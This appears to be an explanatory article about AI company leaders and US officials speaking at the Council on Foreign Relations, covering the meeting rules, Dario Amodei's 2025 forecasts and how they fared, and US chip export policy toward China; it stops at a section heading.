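# Council on Foreign Relations events with AI company leaders and US officials

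## Who from the AI companies speaks at the Council on Foreign Relations, and under what rules?

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) is an American membership organisation for people who work on foreign policy or follow it closely. It was founded in 1921, has its headquarters in New York and a second office in Washington, runs a think tank and publishes the magazine *Foreign Affairs*, according to CFR's *About CFR*. Much of its work consists of meetings where a guest, such as a minister, a general or a chief executive, talks and members ask questions. Executives of AI companies have spoken at these meetings, and some of their remarks about their technology later reached a far larger public.

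CFR says it has more than 5,000 individual and corporate members. According to its *Informing the United States' Engagement With the World*, the largest share of them are outside both New York and Washington. Under CFR's *By-Laws of the Council*, the board elects every member, and all but honorary members must be US citizens or permanent residents who have applied for citizenship. People aged 28 to 36 at the start of their term can join for five years as "term members".

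CFR "takes no institutional positions on matters of policy", according to its *Living Our Values*. The rule dates from CFR's founding, and the board reconfirmed it in 1973. Nobody may claim to speak for CFR on a question of foreign policy, but individuals may take sides. The more than eighty full-time and adjunct fellows in CFR's think tank publish policy recommendations under their own names, and guests speak for themselves. An AI executive who argues at CFR for a particular law therefore gets a stage and an audience but no endorsement. The rule does not cover CFR's choice of whom to invite.

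### How a meeting runs

Dario Amodei, chief executive and cofounder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spoke at CFR on 10 March 2025. CFR's president, Michael Froman, was the "presider", who chairs the meeting and questions the speaker. According to the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Froman began by saying that he would ask questions for about thirty minutes and then take questions from the audience, which was roughly 150 people in the hall and 350 online.

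People in the hall stood up, gave their names and asked questions. Cam Kerry of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, asked how developers would keep improving their models if they ran out of training data. An operator then connected the technology investor Esther Dyson, who thought humans and their business models were a bigger risk than the AI itself. CFR later put the transcript on its website.

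This format lets a speaker make claims without much rebuttal. CFR tells presiders in its guidelines not to "mute controversy" and warns speakers to expect vigorous questions. Froman began by asking Amodei what to tell a cynic who thought Anthropic's talk of its mission was marketing. But there was no second expert to dispute Amodei's forecasts, and Kerry did not get to reply to Amodei's answer. Froman asked the follow-up, which was about what else might halt progress.

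Several terms used in the conversation come up at most of CFR's meetings on AI. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Scaling laws are measured patterns in which AI models improve predictably with more computation and data. Amodei said he and his future cofounders had measured this when a model cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and had forecast that it would still hold at a billion dollars and beyond. Export controls are US rules that restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. The AI Safety Institute (AISI) was the US government body that tested AI models for security risks, and the government later renamed it. Amodei already thought the name was a poor choice, since the institute's actual work was measuring risks to national security.

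### Who may repeat what

Amodei spoke on the record, so anyone could quote him by name, and journalists did so within days. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Predicts AI Will Take Over Coding in 12 Months* reported his forecast about programmers via Business Insider.

An on-the-record meeting is formally an exception to the non-attribution rule in CFR's *Rules, Guidelines, and Practices*. Under that rule, participants may use the ideas they hear, but may not attribute a statement to its speaker in the media or in a public forum, or knowingly pass it to somebody who will. A CFR officer can lift the rule for a meeting by announcing it in advance, and recording or press coverage also requires the speaker's agreement. The notice can be a line on the programme. CFR's *A Conversation With Secretary Antony Blinken* (2023), the card for a meeting with the then secretary of state, put the talk and the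 questions on the record and warned members that CFR might record them.

The board adopted the rule's present wording in 1977 and has amended it twice since. Under the accompanying commentary, a government official may tell colleagues and superiors in a memo what a speaker said at CFR. A lawyer may do the same for partners, and a corporate officer for other corporate officers. None of them may attribute the statement to the speaker on television, in a classroom or in an agency newsletter. A member who breaks the rule risks suspension or expulsion.

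For anyone tracing the influence of AI companies on policy, the permission to write memos matters more than the prohibitions. If an executive privately briefs members on what the next model will be able to do, an official who attended may circulate the briefing inside a department, with the executive's name, and outsiders will be unable to tell that it happened, who was there or what the executive claimed. CFR opens its substantive records after twenty-five years, in a library at Princeton University, so the papers of a private meeting in 2025 will become available around 2050. Even then, a reader must promise in writing not to attribute anything in them to a living person without that person's written consent.

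It is hard to estimate how much of CFR's work on AI takes place in private. CFR's brochure *About CFR* (2015) described most CFR sessions as open only to members, though a members-only session can still be on the record. CFR sometimes publishes a summary. *Council of Councils Fifteenth Annual Conference* (2026) reports on a 2026 meeting at CFR in Washington, where thirty-three people from nineteen institutes in eighteen countries discussed how to govern AI and worked through a tabletop exercise on the geopolitics of frontier AI. The report gives much less detail than a transcript would.

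The rules a presider announces for a meeting don't always match what CFR later publishes. On 12 November 2024 Kat Duffy, CFR's senior fellow for digital and cyberspace policy, opened a members' roundtable under "Chatham House rules", which she said meant that people could discuss the content without attributing it. The speaker was Sebastian Elbaum, a computer scientist then spending a year at CFR as its first technologist in residence. Halfway through a joke about asking CFR's chief executive for a trip to Hawaii, Elbaum checked with Duffy that nobody was recording. CFR published the whole meeting, including that exchange, on its website as *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Presumably somebody agreed to the release afterwards.

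### The speakers

CFR held meetings on AI before the companies that build frontier models took part. *How Artificial Intelligence is Reshaping Our World*, a session at a 2023 conference for CFR's term members, featured a McKinsey researcher, an engineer from a battery company who had earlier run AI programmes at the Pentagon, and a specialist in online safety. Between April 2024 and May 2025 at least five public meetings featured people from companies that build, sell or finance AI, or researchers who track the industry.

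| Date | Speaker | Series or occasion | Presider | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 April 2024 | Rachel Gillum, vice president, Salesforce (on a panel) | CFR luncheon at the International Studies Association, San Francisco | James Lindsay, CFR | AI and foreign policy |
| Probably 31 January 2025 | Reid Hoffman, Microsoft board member and early investor in OpenAI | Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture | Deven Parekh, Insight Partners | AI and human agency |
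| 10 March 2025 | Dario Amodei, chief executive, Anthropic | CEO Speaker Series | Michael Froman, CFR | US leadership in AI; the outlook for frontier models |
| Spring 2025 | Russell Wald and James Landay, Stanford; Yolanda Gil, University of Southern California; Sebastian Elbaum, CFR | Presentation of the 2025 AI Index | Vijay Vaitheeswaran, *The Economist* | The state of AI; the US and China |
| 12 May 2025 | Jack Clark, cofounder, Anthropic (on a panel) | Transition 2025 | Kat Duffy, CFR | AI and national security |

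Amodei is the only head of a frontier company among the CFR speakers identified here. A search of CFR's website for people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind found no meeting at which either company's chief executive spoke, though this does not prove that neither has spoken there. The search did not cover people from Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia or xAI by name. OpenAI's Sam Altman discussed geopolitics at Brookings, a rival institution, in a webinar on 7 May 2024 (*Shifting Geopolitics in the Age of AI*, 2024).

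Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is nearly an exception. Sebastian Mallaby, a CFR fellow, interviewed him for more than thirty hours for a biography, but Mallaby, not Hassabis, was the speaker at CFR's own launch event, part of the *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*. SF Station also listed a conversation between Hassabis and Mallaby in San Francisco, and City Arts & Lectures named CFR as co-presenter.

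Amodei spoke in CFR's *CEO Speaker Series*, which is for business leaders in general and has featured the heads of Chevron, TotalEnergies, Lockheed Martin, PayPal and United Airlines. As of April 2026, he was the only one of the twelve speakers on its page who ran an AI company. The series lets chief executives share their views on commerce and foreign policy. Amodei used it in a less usual way, to make forecasts, with dates, about how AI would affect other industries.

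Hoffman, who cofounded LinkedIn, spoke as an investor and author, and Parekh began by telling the audience about Hoffman's Microsoft board seat and early stake in OpenAI. In the CFR lecture, *What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future?*, Hoffman argued that AI will let people do more, especially once those around them have it too, just as people benefit both from their own cars and from a doctor's car that allows house calls. He wanted fast development, with regulators measuring particular harms as they appear. He made an exception for releasing a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), since others could then adapt the model to give advice on making anthrax. The date of the lecture is slightly uncertain. McWade (2025), who attended, puts it on a Friday in the blog post *LinkedIn Founder Asks What Could Go Right With AI?*, and Hoffman mentioned that his book had come out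 that Tuesday, which points to 31 January. But Hoffman also guessed that the new administration was "nine days in", which would make it the 29th.

Gillum was responsible for the ethical use of technology at Salesforce, which sells business software. According to CFR's listing for *Foreign Policy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, she was on the panel in San Francisco with a Berkeley policy researcher and a CFR fellow.

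No AI company had a speaker at the AI Index evening, but the event gave members data to check the companies' claims against. Wald, executive director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, presented highlights from the AI Index, the institute's yearly statistical report, which was nearly 500 pages long in 2025. According to CFR's *Artificial Intelligence in 2025* (2025), American institutions produced forty notable models in 2024, China fifteen and Europe three. Private AI investment in the United States was $109.1 billion, nearly twelve times the Chinese figure. But on two widely used tests, one of general knowledge and one of programming, the gap in quality between American and Chinese models shrank from double digits in 2023 to almost nothing a year later.

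Wald also said that models had become more expensive to train but cheaper to use. Training the first transformer, the design behind today's language models, cost under $700 in 2017, while training Google's Gemini Ultra some years later cost nearly $200 million. That increase helps to explain why industry now produced about 90 per cent of notable models. The price of using a system at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold in two years.

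Wald forecast that if the gap kept narrowing, China would most likely overtake the United States within a year. Elbaum, on the panel that followed, was more doubtful that the trend would continue. He agreed that American dominance at the frontier was in question, but thought the gap might stop closing, because leading is much harder than following. His view has held up better, since the strongest public models at the end of 2026 were still American, with the best Chinese ones some months behind. He also proposed judging dominance by whose models the rest of the world builds on, and thought China had gained a real advantage there by releasing its models' weights. Gil wanted the argument to move on from today's models to public funding for whatever comes after them.

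The Index depends partly on the industry it measures. Wald told the audience that people from industry and academia help produce it, and that GitHub, Accenture, McKinsey and LinkedIn supply data. Jack Clark of Anthropic co-chaired its steering committee, and CFR mentioned both roles when it introduced him on the 12 May panel with CFR's Adam Segal, *National Security in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

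## What did Dario Amodei predict there in March 2025, and how has it held up?

On 10 March 2025, Amodei made several forecasts with dates at CFR. He was much too early about AI writing most code, and right about how soon Anthropic would need stricter safeguards against biological weapons. His largest claims are not yet due or have no date.

| Forecast | When | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
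| AI writes 90 per cent of code | June to September 2025 | Missed; Anthropic got there about a year late, and the industry has not |
| AI writes essentially all code | March 2026, as a possibility | Did not happen |
| Models match Nobel Prize winners in many fields | March 2027 to March 2029, with 70 to 80 per cent confidence | Not yet due; very strong in mathematics, weaker in research judgement |
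| Anthropic's models reach AI Safety Level 3 | Perhaps during 2025 | Anthropic applied the safeguards in May 2025 |
| AI does everything humans can, in every industry | "Eventually" | Little sign of it in overall employment |

Amodei told the audience more than once that he might be wrong. He said that the general public, who mostly saw chatbots, could turn out to be right, and that he could be "high on my own supply".

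### Code

Froman asked whether AI would let people do more or leave them on the sofa collecting a basic income. Amodei used the example of programming, where he thought AI was advancing fastest. According to the Council on Foreign Relations transcript, he expected AI to be writing 90 per cent of the code in three to six months, and said that in twelve months it "may" be writing essentially all of it. He said programmers would still decide what to build, how it should fit with other people's code and whether the design was secure.

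He did not say whose code he meant. His lead-in, "What we are finding", suggests he was generalising from Anthropic. But Fortune (2025) took him to mean everyone's code, which is how most listeners would have understood him.

On that reading the forecast failed badly. When the six months were up, The Information asked Claude whether it had come true. Claude's answer gave the forecast an F and estimated that AI generated 20 to 25 per cent of the code that reached production. A chatbot's digest of industry surveys is weak evidence, but Fortune (2026) gave a similar range in January, 20 to 40 per cent for most businesses other than Anthropic. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) reports that by the autumn a survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, put AI's share of new code at 47 per cent.

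Google was further along. Its chief executive said in April 2026 that AI generated 75 per cent of the company's new code, up from 50 per cent the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). So even a company that builds frontier models was well short of 90 per cent a year after Amodei spoke. Nobody has measured the whole industry, and surveys differ in what they count. One that EconoTimes cites includes code that AI "significantly assisted" as well as code it generated.

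The prediction is harder to judge for Anthropic's own code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Jack Clark co-wrote, reports that Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into the company's shared codebase before the launch of Claude Code, its programming tool, in February 2025. Amodei was therefore predicting, a few weeks after the launch, that this share would rise to nearly all of the code by September.

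About seven months after the CFR meeting, Amodei told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether Claude wrote 90 per cent of all Anthropic's code, Amodei narrowed the claim to "many teams" and said it wasn't uniform. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, put the average nearer 50 per cent of merged code, with only a minority of teams at 90. Redwood relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders can't check its number. It judged the forecast false, though it allowed that the share might approach 90 per cent if single-use scripts were counted. Amodei's failure to admit that the forecast was wrong worried Redwood more than the error did.

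The later figures support Redwood. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of merged code in May 2026, by Anthropic's count, which the company calls conservative. It wrote more than 90 per cent of contributions to the codebase in September 2026, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing. If the two counts are comparable, Anthropic passed 90 per cent between fourteen and eighteen months after the forecast. Eighteen months is three times the outer limit Amodei gave, and everyone else was still below 90 per cent by then.

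Amodei expected human productivity to rise as long as programmers still did part of the job. There is evidence that it has, but by less than the share of code written by AI suggests. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms, comparing changes at those that adopted AI coding tools earlier with changes at those that adopted them later. The tools raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry over into software output or employment. With AI agents, code review was the bottleneck. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent a larger share of changes back for revision.

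Anthropic ran into the same bottleneck. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company said this almost certainly overstated the real gain. In a poll of 130 research staff that March, the median guess was that AI let them produce about four times as much. 金融界 reports a multiple of more than forty-five for the third quarter. The two code multiples may use different averages, but a count that can jump that far in three months is a poor measure of productivity.

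### Nobel Prize winners in a data centre

Amodei mainly predicted that in "another two years, three years, maybe four years" models would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields. They would do any job a person can do remotely on a computer, including tasks that take weeks or months. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase from his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, and acknowledged that the physical world would still slow the models down.

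In 2019, when models could barely produce a coherent paragraph, Amodei and his colleagues used scaling laws to forecast that within five years models would help people write code and earn billions of dollars. Both happened, and he said the same trend now pointed to genius-level models. That record is a reason to take his new prediction seriously, but scaling laws don't show what point on the curve matches a Nobel Prize winner's ability, and Amodei proposed no test for reaching that level.

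The earliest of his dates is March 2027, so this forecast can't be proved wrong yet. In mathematics it already looks cautious. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the famous Navier–Stokes problem that about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit, saying that OpenAI used a method from his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. Credit is less in doubt for the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a basic assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. Anthropic reported in October that an internal Claude model had found the core of the refutation with no human input. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November.

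AI has done less well at ordinary office research. Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, gave six recent models tasks from its own work and marked the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent of that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent. The models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings.

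The two sets of results are more compatible than they seem. A famous conjecture is already fully stated and a computer can check the proof, while much of the work in Epoch's tasks was deciding what mattered, which no automatic check can assess. Anthropic found a similar weakness in its own models. It took 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked models what they would have done. Suggestions from its best model, Claude Mythos Preview, were better than the researcher's move 64 per cent of the time. But when the researcher's move had been good, models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time. Another copy of Claude did the judging. By September, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, which leaves most of it with people.

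Task length gives a rough check on the part of the forecast about weeks and months. METR, which tests how long a task models can finish, found that Mythos Preview could handle software tasks that take a person at least sixteen hours. METR's usual measure requires success only half the time. Anthropic says this length has been doubling about every four months. If that continued from April 2026, models would reach a working month, about 170 hours, around the middle of 2027. That is within Amodei's window, but a model that failed half of its month-long projects would still fall short of a Nobel laureate.

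In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that AI progress had gone about as he expected, give or take a year or two, but that he might not have predicted how far ahead coding would get.

Amodei said at CFR that he most looked forward to AI's effect on medicine. He said medicine's past successes had mostly been against viruses and bacteria, and that AI might solve diseases of whole systems, such as cancer, Alzheimer's and depression. He gave a more modest example. Novo Nordisk, the maker of Ozempic, used Claude to draft the report that follows a clinical trial, which normally takes about ten weeks. Claude took ten minutes, and people spent three days checking the draft. This saves time on paperwork but doesn't speed up the trial itself, and Amodei agreed that trials and regulation would limit the pace of progress.

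### What could stop it

When Kerry asked about running out of data, Amodei said that reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps and then train on their own reasoning, need less outside data. He added that if data did run out in 2030, models might already have reached genius level. A year or two earlier, he said, he would have put data among the three most likely obstacles.

When Froman asked for the current three, Amodei ranked an interruption to the supply of AI chips first, for instance because of a military conflict over the "small, disputed territory" that makes them, by which he clearly meant Taiwan. He also feared that a belief that progress would stop could make it stop, by causing a stock market fall large enough to leave AI companies short of capital. Finally, reasoning models might prove less general than they looked. They had mostly worked on mathematics and programming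 so far, but he thought that extending them to other tasks would not be "terribly difficult".

None of these has halted progress, but the exposure to capital markets has grown. Anthropic applied in October 2026 to list its shares on Nasdaq (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Using that filing, Mowshowitz calculated in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company had $131 billion in hand and commitments to buy roughly $800 billion of computing. It can meet those commitments only if revenue keeps growing or investors keep providing money. The doubt about reasoning models also remains, since their most impressive successes are still in mathematics and code, the two fields Amodei named.

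### Biological weapons and the AI Safety Levels

Froman asked at what level the risk became "existential". Amodei did not name one, but he explained how Anthropic classifies risk. Its responsible scaling policy, first published in 2023, sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own required safeguards. He compared them to laboratory biosafety levels, which require stricter containment for more dangerous pathogens. Anthropic's models at the time were at ASL-2, where the risks are comparable to those of other technologies. An ASL-3 model could guide an unskilled person through work on chemical, biological or radiological weapons that would otherwise need something like a doctorate in virology.

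Amodei said Anthropic's latest model was not at ASL-3 but was "getting there", and that "we may actually hit that this year". He said that without safeguards, models at that level would raise the number of people able to do highly destructive things from the tens of thousands to the tens of millions.

That is a thousandfold increase, and Amodei didn't show how he got it. He seems to have compared the number of people with advanced training in the relevant science to the number who could follow a model's instructions. This treats knowledge as the main barrier, but an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and very few people want to kill on that scale. Still, if even a tiny fraction of people would use such an ability, multiplying the number who have it is dangerous, even if the increase isn't exactly a thousandfold.

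The forecast about timing came true within eleven weeks. On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and switched on the ASL-3 safeguards Amodei had described. They included filters that block dangerous answers on weapons, and tighter security against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the ASL-3 threshold, but that it had not confirmed the danger Amodei described.

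Amodei had told CFR that even after developers and the government test a model, they don't know what it can do until a million people are using it. He said AI models can't be mathematically proven to behave as intended, as ordinary software sometimes can. He asked Froman to imagine being the quality-assurance engineer for a human being and having to guarantee that the person would never do a particular bad thing. To address this problem, Anthropic watched how people used each model for early signs of what they might do with the next.

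This is awkward for a policy that sets safeguards by measured ability, because developers test a model before release and learn what it can do afterward. Acting before the evidence is in, as Anthropic did with Opus 4, is a sensible response, but it does nothing about other companies' models. Filters work while a model stays on its developer's servers, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can try to remove its safeguards, as Hoffman had warned.

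In March 2025 Amodei cited the policy as proof of Anthropic's seriousness and said its commitments had held up "pretty well" so far. Anthropic has since loosened the policy's central promise. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to holding back a model if the required safeguards were not ready. The third version, from February 2026, dropped the promise to stop unilaterally and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic later wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, and Mowshowitz found the same condition in the listing documents.

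### Work

Amodei extended his forecast about code to other jobs. He said programmers would at first keep the small parts of their work that AI did badly, but AI would take these over one by one and "eventually" do everything humans can, in every industry. He thought it was better for this to happen to everyone than to a random half of the workforce, because society would in effect be calling that half useless. Froman asked, to laughter, "And instead we're going to say, you're all useless?" Amodei said people would have to stop tying their worth to their economic value, and pointed out that chess champions are still celebrities almost thirty years after a computer beat Garry Kasparov.

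The forecast gave no date, so it can't be proven wrong, but the figures for 2026 show that AI has displaced some workers and left most in their jobs. US unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November, though payrolls shrank by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Fortune reported in December 2026 that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month in a country with well over 150 million workers. The count may include cuts that companies would have made anyway, and it would miss any reductions in hiring that they didn't announce.

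In programming, where Amodei expected the change first, junior developers are under more strain than senior ones. Salivio (2026), in *AI use rises as developers still value coding skills*, reports on a European survey in which 94 per cent of respondents had AI tools at their workplace and junior developers were under pressure. Yet 82 per cent still thought it worthwhile to learn to code. This looks like the stage Amodei described, in which humans still do the parts of the job that AI can't, but the survey doesn't show whether AI will take over those parts too.

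He also asked the audience to imagine AI raising economic growth to 10 per cent a year, enough to erase the deficit and pay for the disruption. He called this hypothetical "crazy town".

### The "I quit this job" button

Carmem Domingues, an AI specialist, asked Amodei why Anthropic had hired a researcher, Kyle Fish, to study the welfare of AI models, and whether it had an equivalent team for human welfare. Amodei answered only the first part, with what he called probably the craziest thing he had said. He takes a functionalist view of experience, which holds that experience depends on how a system works, not what it is made of. He thought that if models come to do most of what people do, in similar ways, it is worth asking whether they have experiences that count morally, though he said they "may not have any".

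Anthropic was therefore thinking of giving models at work a button labelled "I quit this job". If models kept pressing it during particular kinds of unpleasant work, people should perhaps pay attention, even though the presses would not prove that the models suffered.

In August 2025 Anthropic released a narrower feature that let Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 end conversations in its consumer chat apps. Claude could do this as a last resort when a user stayed abusive or kept demanding harmful material after several refusals, or when a user asked it to end the chat. The user could start a new conversation immediately. Anthropic told the models not to use the feature with people who might be about to hurt themselves or others.

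The button Amodei described would have let models quit tasks, and the pattern of presses across many kinds of work might also have shown which tasks they avoided. A feature for extreme conversations, with instructions on when to use it, yields much less of that information. It also leaves out the paid work that companies give Claude through their own software, which is the work that most resembles a job.

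## What have company speakers and US officials said there about China and government policy?

At CFR in March 2025, Amodei mainly asked the US government to keep advanced AI chips out of China. He called this the most important policy for American national security in any field. Nine weeks later the Trump administration withdrew the chip rule he supported, and by January 2026 it was prepared to let China buy better chips than it had allowed the year before.

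### DeepSeek and the case for export controls

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model close in quality to the best American ones. The company said the final training run of the underlying model cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research. Froman said there had been "a fair degree of panic" in Washington. Some people had concluded that export controls didn't work, since a Chinese company had nearly caught up despite them.

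According to the Council on Foreign Relations transcript, Amodei said that the cost of producing a model of a given intelligence falls about fourfold a year as developers find better algorithms. Spending on the best models still rises about tenfold a year, he said, because each dollar buys more intelligence and customers want more of it. DeepSeek's cheap, good model in early 2025 fit the falling costs and was "just another data point". He said that DeepSeek, like Anthropic, had also spent billions on research and other work around the model. He was worried that a Chinese company had matched American engineering for the first time. Until then, the three to five companies at the frontier had all been American.

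His case for controls follows from the first trend. However cheap AI becomes, more chips still produce a better model. Suppose a billion dollars used to buy an "OK" model and now buys a much better one, while the OK model costs $10 million. China can then afford the OK model, but the United States gains more than before by denying it the billion-dollar one.

If the cost of training a given model falls fourfold a year, a model that costs a billion dollars today will cost ten million in about 3.3 years. A country limited to ten-million-dollar training runs would get the model that much later. Controls of this kind preserve a lead, but they don't permanently keep any particular ability from China. That may be enough for military competition, which was Amodei's main concern. It helps much less with a model that can guide someone through making a biological weapon, because such a model is dangerous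 whenever it arrives.

The tenfold growth in spending can't last long either, since it would turn a billion dollars into a trillion in three years. Anthropic has since emphasized algorithms more. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms accounted for most of the recent gains in ability, though computing power was still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This strengthens another request Amodei made at CFR, for government help against industrial espionage, because chip controls don't stop the theft of algorithms. He said some algorithmic secrets were worth $100 million and took up only a few lines of code.

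Amodei was less careful about smuggling. He called DeepSeek's chip count "roughly on par" with that of American companies, then said a few minutes later that it had relatively few chips, some of them smuggled. Louise Shelley, an expert on illicit trade at George Mason University, asked why nobody in her field was discussing chip smuggling. Amodei replied that it should worry them more than guns or fentanyl. He said that smuggling five million chips to China, worth "$20 billion of value or something like that", would drastically change the balance of power.

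Those figures work out to $4,000 a chip. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models at the time, sold for roughly $25,000 or more, so five million would have cost at least $125 billion. That is more than the $115 billion Nvidia earned from all its data-centre products in the year to January 2025. Correcting the mistake makes his scenario far less likely, but it supports his broader claim that nobody could smuggle chips on the scale the frontier companies were planning to use.

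Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, had defended the same controls at CFR on narrower grounds. In a speech on 30 January 2024, published as *The Future of U.S.-China Relations*, he said they were "not about holding anybody back" and covered only technology that could threaten American security. Stephen Hadley, who was presiding and had held the same job under George W. Bush, asked whether Washington should be more candid that the measures would hurt China's economy. Sullivan answered that the administration had explained them to Beijing in advance, and that China had long restricted American business in the name of its own security. Amodei was blunter. He thought whoever dominated AI would have "military and economic dominance everywhere", and he wanted to stop China from reaching parity.

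### The diffusion rule

The Commerce Department issued the diffusion rule a week before Biden left office. It gave close allies nearly unrestricted access to American AI chips and barred countries such as China and Russia from buying them. Most other countries fell into a middle tier, limited to roughly 50,000 advanced chips each over about three years unless the buyers met security conditions. Froman raised the objection that countries outside the top tier might turn to China, which would end up running AI infrastructure for most of the world.

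Amodei replied that a middle-tier country could have a very large number of chips if the companies hosting them guaranteed they were not fronts for China. He thought Chinese chips were too poor to be an attractive alternative. He put Nvidia about four years ahead of Huawei, China's main producer, and expected the gap to take ten or twenty years to close. He conceded that export controls might push China to improve its chips faster, but thought the next ten years would decide who dominated AI.

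The administration agreed with Froman's objection. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said would have damaged relations with dozens of countries. Trump was in Saudi Arabia that day and went on to the United Arab Emirates, where the US and Emirati governments announced a huge AI campus. Amodei had told CFR that data centres belonged in the United States or allied countries, because a country with "divided loyalties" could "abscond with a datacenter".

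The restrictions on China itself lasted longer, but the administration loosened those too. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, then allowed them again that summer in return for a share of the revenue. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing such sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. At Davos that month, Amodei compared the decision to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

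### Selling American AI abroad

Amodei's answer to Froman dealt only with hardware. On the May 2025 panel, the day before the rule's withdrawal, Adam Segal was concerned that a country can run Chinese models on American chips. Shaarik Zafar of Meta, which was then giving away the weights of its own models, asked how poorer countries would get access to expensive AI. Segal said Chinese firms were already adapting their models to local needs, charging less and offering far more training, according to the Council on Foreign Relations transcript. He called this a long-term concern for the United States, which had focused mainly on whose models scored highest.

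By spring 2026, two State Department officials were describing a policy based on that concern. They were Jacob Helberg, the under secretary for economic affairs, who had come from the software company Palantir, and Jeremy Lewin, who ran foreign assistance and had worked with Elon Musk. In the CFR transcript *A New Wave of Foreign Assistance*, Lewin said the United States had largely lost the race to build mobile networks in developing countries to China and should not repeat this with AI. The plan was to offer the "full stack", meaning everything from energy and minerals to chips and models.

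Helberg's main policy tool was Pax Silica, a coalition of countries that each supply part of the technology supply chain. He said that Finland had joined that day and that the Philippines had provided 4,000 acres for a possible industrial park. When the presider, Afsaneh Beschloss, asked how AI would help poor countries, Helberg said they could earn money from the parts of the chain they were suited to. Lewin added that they would get American AI models, though he called the distribution of AI's benefits a "very hard and abstract policy question".

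Helberg and Lewin's view is closer to Segal's than to Amodei's, although all of them want American AI to win. Helberg and Lewin feared that China would sell chips abroad if the US didn't, whereas Amodei's concern was that American chips sold abroad would end up serving China.

Helberg also made much smaller economic claims than Amodei, who had asked his audience to imagine growth of 10 per cent a year. Helberg thought AI might push growth in leading economies above 3 per cent. As early evidence, he said that Pax Silica's members had grown by 3 to 4 per cent since ChatGPT's release, against about 1 per cent for the G20. But the G20 includes China and India and has grown by about 3 per cent a year, so he may have meant the G7. Even with the right comparison, the members' growth would be weak evidence of AI's effect, because countries with strong technology industries differ from the rest in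 many other ways.

### Talking to China

Days before speaking at CFR, Sullivan met China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, in Bangkok, where they prepared a new dialogue on AI risks that Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to the previous November. When Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy asked about a European treaty on AI and human rights, Sullivan said the United States and China had very different visions of how to govern AI, so their dialogue would focus on managing risk. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva that May. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

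When Froman asked about the dialogue four months later, Amodei supported it but was "not especially optimistic". He could imagine democracies passing laws to restrain their own companies, but he thought two rivals racing for a technology with so much economic and military value were unlikely to slow down much. He saw more hope for a narrow agreement on AI systems that act against human interests, since such systems would threaten both countries. He thought strong evidence of the danger would make cooperation easier.

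Events so far have fitted this fairly well. According to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), in September 2026 the two governments announced a new AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Neither country has promised to slow down.

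### What Clark wanted the government to test

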